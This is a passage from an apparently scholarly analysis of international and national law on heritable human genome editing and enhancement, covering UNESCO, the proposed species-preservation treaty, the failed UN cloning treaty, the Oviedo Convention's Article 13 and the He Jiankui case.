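The committee has since taken a firmer position than the text. The lawyer Niall Coghlan treats Article 24 as an implied prohibition of heritable editing. He reports in *Heritable human genome editing* that the committee found no reason to change it in 2003 and called for a moratorium in 2015. Other lawyers think that human rights law does not currently prohibit such editing, but Coghlan considers that reading arguable rather than the most plausible. The experts behind the 2015 advice were worried about changes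 that descendants would inherit, but they also called genome editing "unquestionably one of the most promising undertakings of science", according to Technology Networks' *UNESCO Calls for Ban on “Editing” of Human DNA*.

The International Bioethics Committee's *Report of the IBC on Updating Its Reflection on the Human Genome* (2015) also addressed enhancement, which the declaration never mentions. The committee warned of new discrimination and stigma against people who cannot afford enhancement or do not want it. This warning is the closest UNESCO's work on the genome comes to addressing unenhanced humans, but it is advice on how to interpret a nonbinding declaration. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Human Genome and Human Rights recommendations* (2015) called the committee's recommendations "aspirational and symbolic."

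### Gurcan's criticism of the dignity argument

The committee held that enhancement and nonmedical selection "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings". Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, sets out the argument behind this claim. Human dignity is a justified principle that society should not violate. Choosing a child's traits for nonmedical reasons and genetically enhancing body cells both violate it, so society should forbid them. Gurcan leaves heritable editing aside and attributes the argument to the declaration as well as to the committee, though only the committee made it.

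Part of the criticism concerns what dignity means. Citizens disagree about religion and the good life, so Gurcan thinks a state should restrict liberty only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. If dignity means living within present human limits, it is one ideal among several and cannot support a ban. Gurcan prefers the thinner principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, whatever gives people their worth.

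Unequal genes do not by themselves violate that principle. A basketball player's height brings a higher income and better health care, but nobody proposes to redistribute genes. Societies tax the income and make sure shorter people keep equal standing. Gurcan asks why differences made by technology should be harder to handle than natural ones of the same size.

The difficulty may be the size and kind of the advantage. Height helps a basketball player win games but doesn't help them draft contracts or argue in court, whereas a large general gain in intelligence would help in almost every institution that is supposed to keep inequality in check. Gurcan leaves the choice of safeguards to democratic decision, with a constitution and judges to restrain a discriminatory majority. If most voters and judges were enhanced, Anna would be relying on enhanced people to restrain themselves.

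Gurcan would permit genetic enhancement under certain conditions. Additions to the declaration would state that people with and without a genetic enhancement are equals, and would oblige states to protect people from pressure to enhance and to meet everyone's basic needs as the demand for skills changed. Gurcan would ban any enhancement that created a permanent, undesirable gap between its first users and people who got it later. That ban could cover a great many cognitive enhancements, because people who become more intelligent first can use the advantage to stay ahead.

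### The Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species

Three health lawyers proposed a much stronger instrument after a conference in Boston in September 2001. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, published the text of a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Of all the genetic instruments, it is the one most directly aimed at protecting ordinary humans from enhanced ones. It has six short articles:

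- Article 1 requires states to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with embryos, eggs or sperm that carry an intentional heritable change, and to use criminal law where reasonable.
- Article 2 requires the same for cloning by any technique.
- Article 3 requires national oversight of fertility clinics and of laboratories that use human embryos.
- Article 4 sets up a conference of the member states and a secretariat.
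- Article 5 rules out reservations, so a state could not join and exempt itself from part of the treaty.
- Article 6 defines the terms.

The ban has no exception for preventing disease, but it doesn't stop laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy. The draft covers cloning by any technique, which guards against a problem that arose in Britain. In November 2001 an English judge ruled that Britain's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Parliament passed a new criminal law within about two weeks, and a higher court later reversed the ruling.

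The preamble warns of dangers to people both with and without altered genes. It says that those with altered genes might be "treated unequally or deprived of their human rights", and that creating a new species could easily lead to genocide or slavery. Yet none of the treaty's six articles gives anyone rights or guarantees their legal status. If a clinic broke the ban and an edited child was born, the treaty would provide for punishing the clinic but would not protect the child or the child's unedited neighbours. The ban also does not cover embryo selection, implants or the enhancement of adults.

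Annas and colleagues left enforcement largely to later negotiation. They wanted monitoring bodies that could publicly denounce violators, and two new international crimes, one for each kind of forbidden pregnancy. They would have liked the International Criminal Court to try these crimes but doubted this would be possible soon.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Ordinarily people may do what the law does not forbid, and anyone who wants a ban has to show the activity is harmful. Annas and colleagues reverse this by borrowing the precautionary principle from environmental law. In the version they quote, whoever proposes a threatening activity has to prove it is more likely to do good than harm. They argue that the only way to shift the burden is to outlaw the activity first, so that its supporters must change the law before they proceed, and that the ban has to be international because scientists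 can move between countries.

They also argue that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humans, so a body that represents everyone on the planet should judge the proof, and that the United Nations is the only candidate. Isasi and Annas (2003), in *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning*, add that once a global ban existed, only the world acting together could lift it.

This is a reasonable way to handle an irreversible change, but the draft never specifies what would count as proof. Doctors could establish that an edit is medically safe by studying cells and animals, but evidence about how an enhanced population would treat its neighbours could come only from an actual enhanced population. The burden of proof might therefore be impossible to meet for social harm, the treaty's main concern, which would make the ban permanent in practice. The US National Academy of Sciences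 took a different approach in 2002, when it recommended a legal ban on reproductive cloning. It wanted the science reviewed within five years, and the ban reconsidered if cloning looked safe and a broad national dialogue favoured reconsideration.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Some couples can have a healthy, genetically related child only if somebody corrects a gene, and Article 1 would prohibit the correction however safe it became. Annas and colleagues note that such couples could challenge a ban on this ground under the US Constitution. They answer that a ban would survive if the physical, psychological or social risks were compelling and the ban was narrow. However, a ban without medical exceptions is not obviously narrow.

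### From a new species to genocide

The argument about the species begins with cloning. Annas and colleagues expect that people who can clone will soon try to alter the copied cell to make "better" children. If this works, a new species or subspecies will emerge, and its members will probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans may foresee this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues conclude that there is a "predictable potential for genocide", and therefore compare species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction.

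The opening step is now outdated, because scientists learned to edit embryos directly and the first edited children were born without cloning. This doesn't weaken the treaty, since Article 1 bans heritable editing by any method.

The claim about a new species is weaker. Biologists commonly separate species by whether their members can have fertile offspring together, and a gene variant that improves memory would not stop its carrier from having children with an unedited partner. The biologist Lee Silver predicted a division into the "GenRich" and the "naturals", but that would require the two groups to hardly mix for generations. Bostrom considers a continuum of differently enhanced people more likely than two separate species (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005).

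However, every historical case of slavery and genocide took place within one species, and Annas and colleagues themselves cite the human history of using differences to justify genocide. That history supports their fear but weakens the case for their remedy. If people have always managed to enslave others who were biologically almost identical to them, keeping the species undivided offers limited protection. Whether a visible group has political power over another seems to matter more, as in Fukuyama's example of medieval aristocrats.

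The article offers little support for its prediction that posthumans will be hostile beyond that history and some fiction. The first enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, teachers and friends, and greater ability does not imply greater cruelty. But their sympathies might not be fixed. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, two defenders of enhancement ask whether posthumans should be free to remove all fellow-feeling for "mere humans". This is a concession, because if people can edit their own motives, past affection does not guarantee continued sympathy. Posthumans could also do grave harm without hostility, as Wikler's well-meaning guardians do when they take away Anna's liberty for her own good.

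Mutual fear is the best-reasoned step in the argument. Suppose an attack would do ordinary people 100 units of harm, and striking first would prevent it but do them 20 units of harm. On this crude reckoning, they gain from striking first if they think an attack is more than 20 per cent likely. The posthumans can reason the same way. Each group then has to allow for the chance that the other will strike out of fear, which raises both groups' estimates of the risk of attack even if neither wants a war.

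In the early decades this logic would threaten the enhanced most, because they would be few and, at first, children. A public campaign that compared creating such children to making weapons could itself increase the fear that the argument depends on. Ordinary people would be in danger later, if the enhanced became numerous or gained control of the police and the army.

Bostrom replies that every society already contains groups that might view others as fit for slavery, and that laws and institutions prevent them from acting on that view. These institutions work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. In the sum above, they make an attack less likely and a first strike worse for whoever launches it. This is a good answer as long as the most capable people remain a minority whom everyone else can jointly restrain. It has little bearing on a society in which enhanced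 people run the institutions, which is the case the treaty is meant to prevent.

The comparison with weapons also leaves out how long the harm would take. A nuclear bomb kills at once, whereas an edited embryo becomes dangerous, on this account, only if it grows up and joins a group that turns violent. Governments would have decades to pass equality laws, widen access or stop further editing. Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their figure, fewer than one person in ten can get contemporary medical care. They may well be right, but widening access is only one possible response, and they do not show that the others would fail.

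### Whether human rights need a single species

The argument about genocide rests on the claim by Annas and colleagues that membership of the human species is central to human rights, so that altering the species threatens their foundation. The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton (2008) rejects this in *Genetic Enhancement*. Fenton concludes that Annas's appeal to human rights gives no good reason against the technology, and sees in it a wider habit of treating human rights as a cure for every ethical problem. Fenton imagines a child born with gills, or unable to reproduce sexually. Nobody would deny that child human rights, though the child might be the beginning of a new species.

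*Bioethics and Human Rights* (2009), which draws on Fenton's paper, argues that most people may differ more from someone with a severe mental disability than from an enhanced person with a better memory. Since they recognise that they owe justice to the disabled person, they will recognise that they owe it to the enhanced person too. This works as reassurance for the enhanced, but Anna is the one whose abilities fall short, and the record of guardianship shows that people can acknowledge someone's rights in principle and still take away most of that person's decisions.

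In a broader attack, the American bioethicist James Hughes (2004) argues in *Humanism for personhood* that the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience is what has value in human life, and he labels the opposing view "human-racism". He argues that rights should belong to every person, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine", and uses John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times. Anna meets that definition, however able other people become.

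But the definition is a test of mental capacity, and Hughes accepts that some living humans, such as the brain-dead, fail it. As with the functional test, more capable minds could raise the threshold. A rule that covers everyone born of human parents has no threshold to raise, which is a good reason to keep species membership in the law. That doesn't support the treaty, though, because a constitution can guarantee rights to all humans and extend them to other persons without forbidding anyone to create those persons.

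Coghlan defends the bans on political grounds. People who disagree about what justifies human rights can still agree on the simple idea that every human has them. Coghlan considers this consensus shallow and historically unusual. Philosophers may find it easy to fit posthumans into a theory of rights, but existing disputes over abortion and animals give reason to doubt that most people would accept the result.

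Coghlan therefore compares the bans to clauses that let a democracy defend itself. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, denies protection to activities aimed at destroying the rights it contains. If heritable editing would destroy the basis of human rights, human rights cannot require states to permit it. By the same comparison, a defender of the bans would have to show that nothing short of a permanent, absolute prohibition would work, and explain why embryo testing, which many countries allow, does not pose the same threat. Coghlan doubts that such a prohibition would be proportionate, and also doubts that it would be enough, because AI and the enhancement of adults could unsettle the same consensus.

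### The failure of the UN cloning treaty

Annas and colleagues wrote their text partly for use in negotiations that had already begun. In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. They chose the General Assembly over UNESCO partly because the United States was not then a member of UNESCO. Under their plan, states would first ban reproductive cloning, which they all seemed to agree on, and then negotiate separately about other genetic techniques. About 80 countries attended the first meeting, in February 2002, and nearly all supported a ban on reproductive cloning.

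The dispute was about research cloning. Research and reproductive cloning both begin when a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell and the egg develops into an embryo. In reproductive cloning a doctor then places the embryo in a womb, while in research cloning scientists take stem cells from it, which destroys it.

The United States, Spain and the Philippines wanted one treaty banning both reproductive and research cloning. They argued that cloning is a single process and that a partial ban would suggest that research cloning was acceptable. For people who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a child, a ban on implantation alone would itself be wrong, because it would let scientists create cloned embryos and then require them to let those embryos die. Belgium, Britain and other countries wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and leave research cloning for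 later. Supporters thought that states could license the research and keep its laboratories apart from fertility clinics.

Isasi and Annas describe several attempts at compromise. Mexico suggested a moratorium on all cloning until a treaty was ready. The Netherlands proposed a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a ban of at most five years on research cloning. South Korea would have let each state opt in or out of the rules on research cloning. In 2003 France and Germany offered a single treaty that banned reproductive cloning and obliged states to prohibit, suspend or regulate research cloning. A US official had said that "no decision is better than a bad decision", and none of these proposals won over the United States.

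By the autumn of 2003, more than 40 states, led by Costa Rica and the United States, were sponsoring a draft for a total ban, while 14 supported a narrower Belgian draft. Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, then moved to postpone the matter for two years. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), the General Assembly's legal committee accepted the motion on 6 November by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions and 17 countries absent. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

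When talks resumed, the states gave up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Opponents of research cloning could read this as a total ban, while other governments could argue that their research was compatible with dignity. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research would continue. The declaration also calls on states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, but doesn't identify any. This provision barely went beyond UNESCO's 1997 declaration, which had far more support.

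### Agreement without a treaty

Nearly every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning. The American-led group wanted a total ban, while Belgium, Britain and their allies wanted a narrow one, and each group preferred no treaty to the other's version. The General Assembly normally adopts conventions by consensus, to give them legitimacy and wide support, so each group could in effect block the other. The likely result was therefore no treaty.

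The rankings differed because governments opposed cloning for different reasons. Some objected to how it would treat the resulting child, so they did not mind cloning embryos that would never become children. Others objected to the use of embryos and could not accept a treaty that ignored it. An American philosopher on the UN's expert panel told delegates that clones were simply people made in a different way and that the ethical issue was the status of the embryo. Because every government wanted a ban on reproductive cloning, opponents of research cloning could withhold their support for one in the hope of getting a ban on both.

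Governments also risked little by holding out for the text they preferred. No country had offered itself as a haven for reproductive cloning, few people wanted a cloned child, and scientists thought the procedure dangerous. Isasi and Annas suggested that the world might have a ban in practice without a convention.

A treaty against enhancement would face the same disagreement about embryos and another about heritable editing to prevent disease. Countries would also be tempted by an advantage that cloning never offered, since enhancement might produce a generation of exceptionally able scientists. The American writer Gregory Stock argued in 2002 that a treaty on heritable modification would be unenforceable because every nation would have an economic incentive to defect. Annas and colleagues cite this objection and point to the then-recent treaty against landmines as a model of how public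 pressure can produce an agreement. The landmine treaty is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because an army that gives up landmines has other weapons, while a country that gave up enhancement as its rivals continued might have no comparable substitute.

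## The Oviedo Convention's ban on heritable changes

When the UN talks failed, Europe already had a binding treaty against heritable editing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. The treaty took effect in December 1999. Most of it concerns ordinary medicine, including consent, research on patients and organ donation, but Article 13 concerns the human genome.

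### What Article 13 forbids

Under Article 13, doctors and scientists may alter a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not intend to cause "any modification" in the genomes of later generations.

The purpose rule in Article 13 gets less attention than the inheritance rule, but it excludes enhancement, even when no child would inherit the change. Suppose a company develops an injection that edits brain cells to improve a healthy adult's memory. The adult consents, and the change cannot be inherited. Article 13 still forbids the injection because its purpose is not to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), a commentary published with the treaty, confirms that the treaty prohibits changes to genetic characteristics unrelated to a disease or ailment.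 Article 13 goes further here than the treaty drafted by Annas and colleagues, which did not restrict the enhancement of adults.

The ban on heritable changes depends on the doctor's aim. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy can alter the DNA in a patient's eggs or sperm, and the explanatory report accepts this as an unwanted side effect. Scientists may also edit eggs and sperm in the laboratory, with approval, as long as nobody uses them to start a pregnancy. *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* (2019) criticizes most academic writing for overlooking this freedom to do basic research.

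States may restrict many of the convention's rights to protect public safety, public health or the rights of others. Article 26 does not allow such restrictions on Article 13, so, as Coghlan points out, the prohibition is absolute wherever it applies. However, a state that joins may enter a reservation for an existing law. Armenia did so for the rule against choosing a child's sex, because its law allows this for families with three children of the same sex. A country that already permitted heritable editing could try to join with a similar reservation. Any member may also leave the convention after a few months' notice.

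### The fears that the drafters recorded

The explanatory report describes an "ultimate fear" that people will modify the genome to produce "individuals or entire groups endowed with particular characteristics and required qualities". It adds that misuse of genetics may endanger the species as well as the individual.

The commentary on Article 13 describes something close to the fear of an enhanced caste, but it leaves open who the victims would be. The phrase "required qualities" suggests people made to order for someone else's purposes, like the servile ranks in Huxley's *Brave New World*. In that case, the victims would be the people with the designed genes. They could also be people without those qualities, but the commentary doesn't discuss what would happen to their votes, work or legal standing.

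The drafting papers suggest that the worry about the species was partly a worry about hybrids of humans and other species, which would not include a person with an edited memory gene. Article 1 protects the "identity" of all human beings. According to the Council of Europe's *Travaux préparatoires de la Convention* (2000), a working group in 1992 took this to mean both belonging to the human species, which ruled out hybrids, and each individual's own genetic identity. Later that year the group accepted the idea that human genes are humanity's common heritage, in the sense that genetic manipulation should not combine humans with other species.

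The drafters therefore seem to have wanted to protect future people from being designed and the species from being altered, with unenhanced people benefiting indirectly at most. Later documents are more explicit about inequality between edited and unedited people. *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report by an Austrian politician for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, warned that enhancement could lead to more discrimination and put the survival of "the human race as we know it" in doubt. The report is good evidence of what politicians now want from Article 13, but not of its purpose in 1997.

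Article 11 might do more for Anna, the unenhanced schoolteacher. It forbids discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage. The Council of Europe's commentary interprets this as unfair discrimination, so states may still take positive measures for people disadvantaged by their genetic inheritance. A health service could offer Anna free screening for diseases that edited people no longer get. But Article 11 applies only within the convention's field of biology and medicine, so it would not govern her bank. Article 12 stops employers and insurers from demanding tests that predict genetic disease, but it would not cover a test for a memory-raising variant, which predicts no disease.

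### Which states are bound

By November 2025, 31 states had ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Armenia ratified most recently, and the convention took effect there in February 2026. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine have signed but not ratified it. Germany and the United Kingdom have neither signed nor ratified it.

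The usual explanation is that Germany found the convention too lax and Britain found it too strict. German critics objected especially to Article 17, which in narrow circumstances permits research on people who cannot consent and will not benefit from it. Germany abstained, along with Belgium and Poland, when the Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention, according to a note to the text. British law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence, which Article 18 forbids. Article 13 is unlikely to be the main obstacle for either country, since both ban heritable editing in their national law, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022) points out.

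Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Japan and the United States helped to prepare the convention and were entitled to sign it, but none did. China, where the first edited children were born, has not joined either. If an enhanced adult moved to France from a country without a ban, the ban in Article 13 would not help unenhanced people there, while Article 11 would protect the newcomer from genetic discrimination. That protection is right, because the newcomer did not choose the edit. But since people edited elsewhere can move in, the convention can only slow the arrival of enhanced people in the countries that have joined.

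### Enforcement

The convention has no police or court of its own. Suppose a clinic in Lisbon advertises the memory injection. Portugal has ratified the convention, so its law must provide a court procedure that can stop an infringement quickly, even before the first patient arrives. The Council of Europe's commentary gives proceedings by a public prosecutor as an example. Portugal must also have sanctions proportionate to the offence and to its possible effects on individuals and society, but the convention does not specify whether they should be fines or prison sentences.

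A patient who suffers "undue damage" is entitled to fair compensation. Anna would find it much harder to claim, because if she is passed over for promotion in favour of someone who had the injection, her loss comes from the employer's choice and only indirectly from the clinic.

TheSecretary General of the Council of Europe may ask a state to explain how its law implements the Oviedo Convention. Individuals cannot bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights under the Oviedo Convention, but they can if the same facts also violate the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 29 of the Oviedo Convention allows the Court to give advisory opinions on what the convention means.

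That advisory power has so far achieved little. The Council's bioethics committee made the first request, asking about the minimum protection that states owe people with mental disorders. The European Court of Human Rights rejected it as outside its competence in *Request for an advisory opinion under Article 29 of the Convention* (2021). Asta (2022), in *The ECtHR’s Decision to Dismiss the First Request*, argues that the decision will probably put this advisory role "back in the attic". Arguments over the wording of Article 13 have therefore been left mostly to committees and scholars.

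### The re-examination of Article 13

In 2015, as the gene-editing tool CRISPR made changes to embryos look feasible, the bioethics committee committed to examining the new techniques in light of the convention. It began formally re-examining Article 13 in November 2020. In June 2021 it concluded that the conditions for changing the article "were not met", although some terms needed explaining.

The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) explains that Article 13 applies to research as well as treatment, and that nobody may use edited eggs, sperm, embryos or their precursor cells to have a child. A preventive intervention must aim to avoid a disease or disorder as defined by internationally accepted medical standards, such as WHO's International Classification of Diseases.

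This gives the purpose rule a clearer boundary, since no edition of the classification lists an ordinary memory as a disorder. But WHO revises the classification, and the current edition has an entry for age-related decline in physical and mental capacities. Although the entry is listed among symptoms rather than diseases, a clinic could cite it to defend an edit that gave a healthy 70-year-old the memory of a 30-year-old, and a regulator would need a good reason to reject that argument.

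The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, then went further than the committee. Its *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), also known as Recommendation 2264, called for the ban to stay even if editing became safe and effective. The Assembly also wanted every member state to ban pregnancies with edited embryos under national law and to oppose permissive rules elsewhere. The governments replied in September 2024 in the Committee of Ministers' *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2024). They urged the remaining states to ratify the convention, but only encouraged members to "take due account" of the request for national bans.

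The Council of Europe's *Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine and Health (2026-2030)* (2025) aims to strengthen implementation of the convention and to adapt existing legal instruments to developments including AI, genomics and neurotechnology, according to Leblanc in *Council of Europe adopts new ‘Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine’*.

### Whether to keep the inheritance rule

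In 2017 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan urged the Council to stop reaffirming an absolute ban and to discuss a rule that would in principle allow heritable gene therapy. Their reply to critics, *Germline gene therapy is compatible with human dignity* (Sykora and Caplan, 2017), relies on the convention's explanatory report. They argue that the report records a fear of producing people with selected characteristics, so the drafters were worried about eugenics rather than about every heritable change. The convention's preamble also says that medicine should benefit future generations, and removing a serious inherited disease from a family would do that.

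In a 1982 recommendation, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asserted a "right to inherit a genetic pattern which has not been artificially changed", but added that this right must not hold back gene therapy for inherited diseases. In *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, Scott and Wilkinson (2017) think the wording suggests that the Assembly was cautiously open to heritable treatment, a position it has since abandoned.

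In *The Council of Europe and the prohibition on human germline genome editing*, Baylis and Ikemoto (2017) argue that the ban rests on dignity and human rights, so better editing tools do not make it obsolete. The commentary on Article 13 doesn't mention safety. Baylis and Ikemoto expect broad definitions of "healthy", "disease" and "disability" to drive genetic selection, and they point to clinics that already sell unproven stem cell "therapies". They also deny that anyone has a right to a genetically related child. They think the ban should stay while the public debates what, if anything, to allow.

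Both sides read the explanatory report fairly. If the drafters feared eugenics, the purpose rule already addresses that fear, and states could drop the inheritance rule for serious diseases without formally legalising any enhancement. However, the purpose rule is much harder to police. A regulator can use a DNA test to establish whether a child carries an edit, but has to infer why the parents wanted it. For Anna, the inheritance rule is valuable mainly as a safeguard for the purpose rule.

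The ban burdens would-be parents who cannot avoid passing on a genetic disease without editing. There are probably few of them, because most couples at risk can use embryo selection instead. Schennach accepts that editing could be the only option in very rare cases. When both parents have cystic fibrosis, for instance, each has two faulty copies of the gene, so every embryo will have the disease. *Fostering responsible research with genome editing technologies*, by European scientists, proposes examining a short list of diseases one by one and leaving the law unchanged until research has clarified the risks. That seems a reasonable compromise, though Article 13 as it stands would not let a clinic act on a favourable result.

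In *Human germline genome editing*, Bernardo Álvarez (2026) argues that the Convention's existing wording may permit some edits, because they manipulate "natural randomness" rather than modify descendants' genomes as such. For example, two healthy carriers of cystic fibrosis each have one faulty and one working copy of the gene, so their child has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies and having the disease. An edit that replaces a faulty copy with a working one produces a child the couple could have had anyway, and adds no new variant to the gene pool.

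The argument is ingenious but hard to reconcile with the Council of Europe's commentary, which specifically rules out modifying sperm or eggs for fertilisation. It would also help carriers, who can usually rely on embryo testing anyway, but not couples who both have cystic fibrosis. Those couples have essentially no natural chance of an unaffected child, so there is no randomness to manipulate.

The inheritance rule would also set little limit if it allowed any change that "could have happened naturally". Suppose two parents each carry one copy of a memory-raising variant at 20 independent places in the genome. The chance that their child inherits two copies at all 20 is (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion. An editor could produce that child deliberately without introducing any new variant. On this reading, the inheritance rule would allow the edit, though the purpose rule would still forbid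 it.

### Four test cases

Embryo selection involves no editing, so Article 13 does not cover it. Article 14 forbids parents to use assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease, and the explanatory report says that Article 12 does not limit the testing of embryos for serious hereditary disease. No article expressly forbids parents to choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The parents' genes and the number of embryos limit the gain from one round of selection. The gain could become large if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, because a laboratory could then run many rounds of selection before anyone was born. A 2017 commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust describes selecting future people by their possible quality of life as central to heritable editing, and an objection to editing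 on that ground would also apply to embryo selection.

Mitochondrial replacement is a harder case. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. To avoid passing on faulty ones, a doctor moves the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, or makes a similar transfer just after fertilisation. Britain legalised this in 2015. According to Scott and Wilkinson, the British government called it germline modification but not "genetic" modification, while a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that it was genetic modification, and heritable if the child was a girl.

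Britain is not bound by Article 13, but members of the convention must decide whether it bans mitochondrial replacement. It is unclear whether "genome" includes mitochondrial DNA and whether swapping a whole set of genes counts as "modification". A doctor might also argue that the aim is a healthy child and that any effect on grandchildren is incidental. This defence is weak, because the child is already a descendant and the genetic change is the means of treatment, whereas chemotherapy damages sperm as a side effect. The Assembly's 2023 recommendation refers only to nuclear DNA, so it does not address the issue. In 2019 a clinic in Athens announced a birth after using mitochondrial replacement to treat infertility, although Greece had ratified the convention in 1998. The procedure does not threaten Anna, since it gives nobody unusual abilities, but it shows how much room members have to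 interpret the ban.

Article 13 does not apply to memory implants, because putting a chip in a healthy brain leaves the genome unchanged. Other articles still require the surgeon to obtain consent and follow professional standards. Two people could therefore gain the same improvement in memory, one lawfully from a chip and the other unlawfully from a gene-editing injection. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect the genome, but very little if the aim is to protect people who have neither enhancement. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing* page lists neurotechnologies as a separate area of work.

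The last case is an edit that prevents disease and also raises ability. Suppose an injection for healthy adults halves the risk of Alzheimer's disease and, as a side effect, greatly improves memory. Preventing Alzheimer's is a permitted purpose, and Article 13 has no rule against welcome side effects, so the injection is probably lawful. However, the explanatory report says, in its remarks on professional standards, that the means of treatment must be proportionate to its aim. A regulator could use this to object to the first injection if a second gave the same protection without improving memory. A patient who still insisted on the first would be showing that they wanted the memory improvement. If only the first existed, the regulator would have to allow it or deny people protection from Alzheimer's.

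The inheritance rule would forbid the same edit in an embryo, whatever its purpose. If states dropped the rule for disease prevention, as Sykora and Caplan's argument suggests they could, parents might lawfully have children with exceptional memories by requesting the edit as protection against Alzheimer's.

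## National bans on gene-edited babies and how they have held

China, Britain, the United States and Japan are not parties to the Oviedo Convention, so its ban on heritable changes does not bind them. Each has its own rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rules differ in how long they last, who can be imprisoned for breaking them and what laboratory research they allow. Of the four countries, only China is known to have had edited children born there, and it passed its criminal ban afterwards.

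### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs in the laboratory and edited the embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. They targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. One woman gave birth to edited twin girls in October 2018, and another gave birth to one edited child in 2019.

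The twins did not need the edit to avoid their father's HIV, because clinics can already wash the virus out of semen. The edit was meant to protect them from infection later in life, which makes it prevention, like a vaccine, rather than enhancement. It may not have worked. The gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru reported that both embryos were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same changes (cited in the notes to Annas 2021, *Genome Editing 2020*).

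China already had rules against this. In 2003 its science and health ministries had issued regulations that barred clinics from genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction, but the regulations carried no prison terms. There was also an international standard. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington, whose organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until two conditions were met:

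- Scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, weighing the risks against the benefits and the alternatives.
- There was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

The statement bound nobody, and it did not explain who would decide whether a consensus existed.

The experiment became public on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on its entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui announced the births the next day, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. More than 300 Chinese scientists signed a letter denouncing the work, and the summit's organisers called it unethical and medically unnecessary.

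In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. It found that the ethics committee's approval form was forged. The conviction was for illegal medical practice, an offence aimed at people who treat patients without a medical licence. Cook reports in *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* that the writer Shao Bowen thinks the prosecution stretched the law to send a message, since no statute had forbidden the experiment. China made such experiments a crime in an amendment to its criminal code that took effect in March 2021.

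### What the four laws forbid

The new Chinese offence is to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. It applies only in "serious" circumstances and carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the circumstances are "especially serious". Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory under research rules. The text refers to edited embryos, so a clinic that fertilised an egg with edited sperm could argue that it had never edited an embryo. A court would probably reject that argument, but clearer wording would have prevented it.

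Britain's law avoids this difficulty by defining what clinics may do. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, nobody may place an embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo", meaning one that comes from an ordinary egg and ordinary sperm and has had no DNA altered in any of its cells. Anyone who breaks this rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. A new technique remains unlawful until Parliament allows it, so the definition does not go out of date as the one in the 2001 cloning case did. Ministers can make exceptions for mitochondrial disease with Parliament's approval, as they did in 2015, but edits to nuclear DNA would require a new Act.

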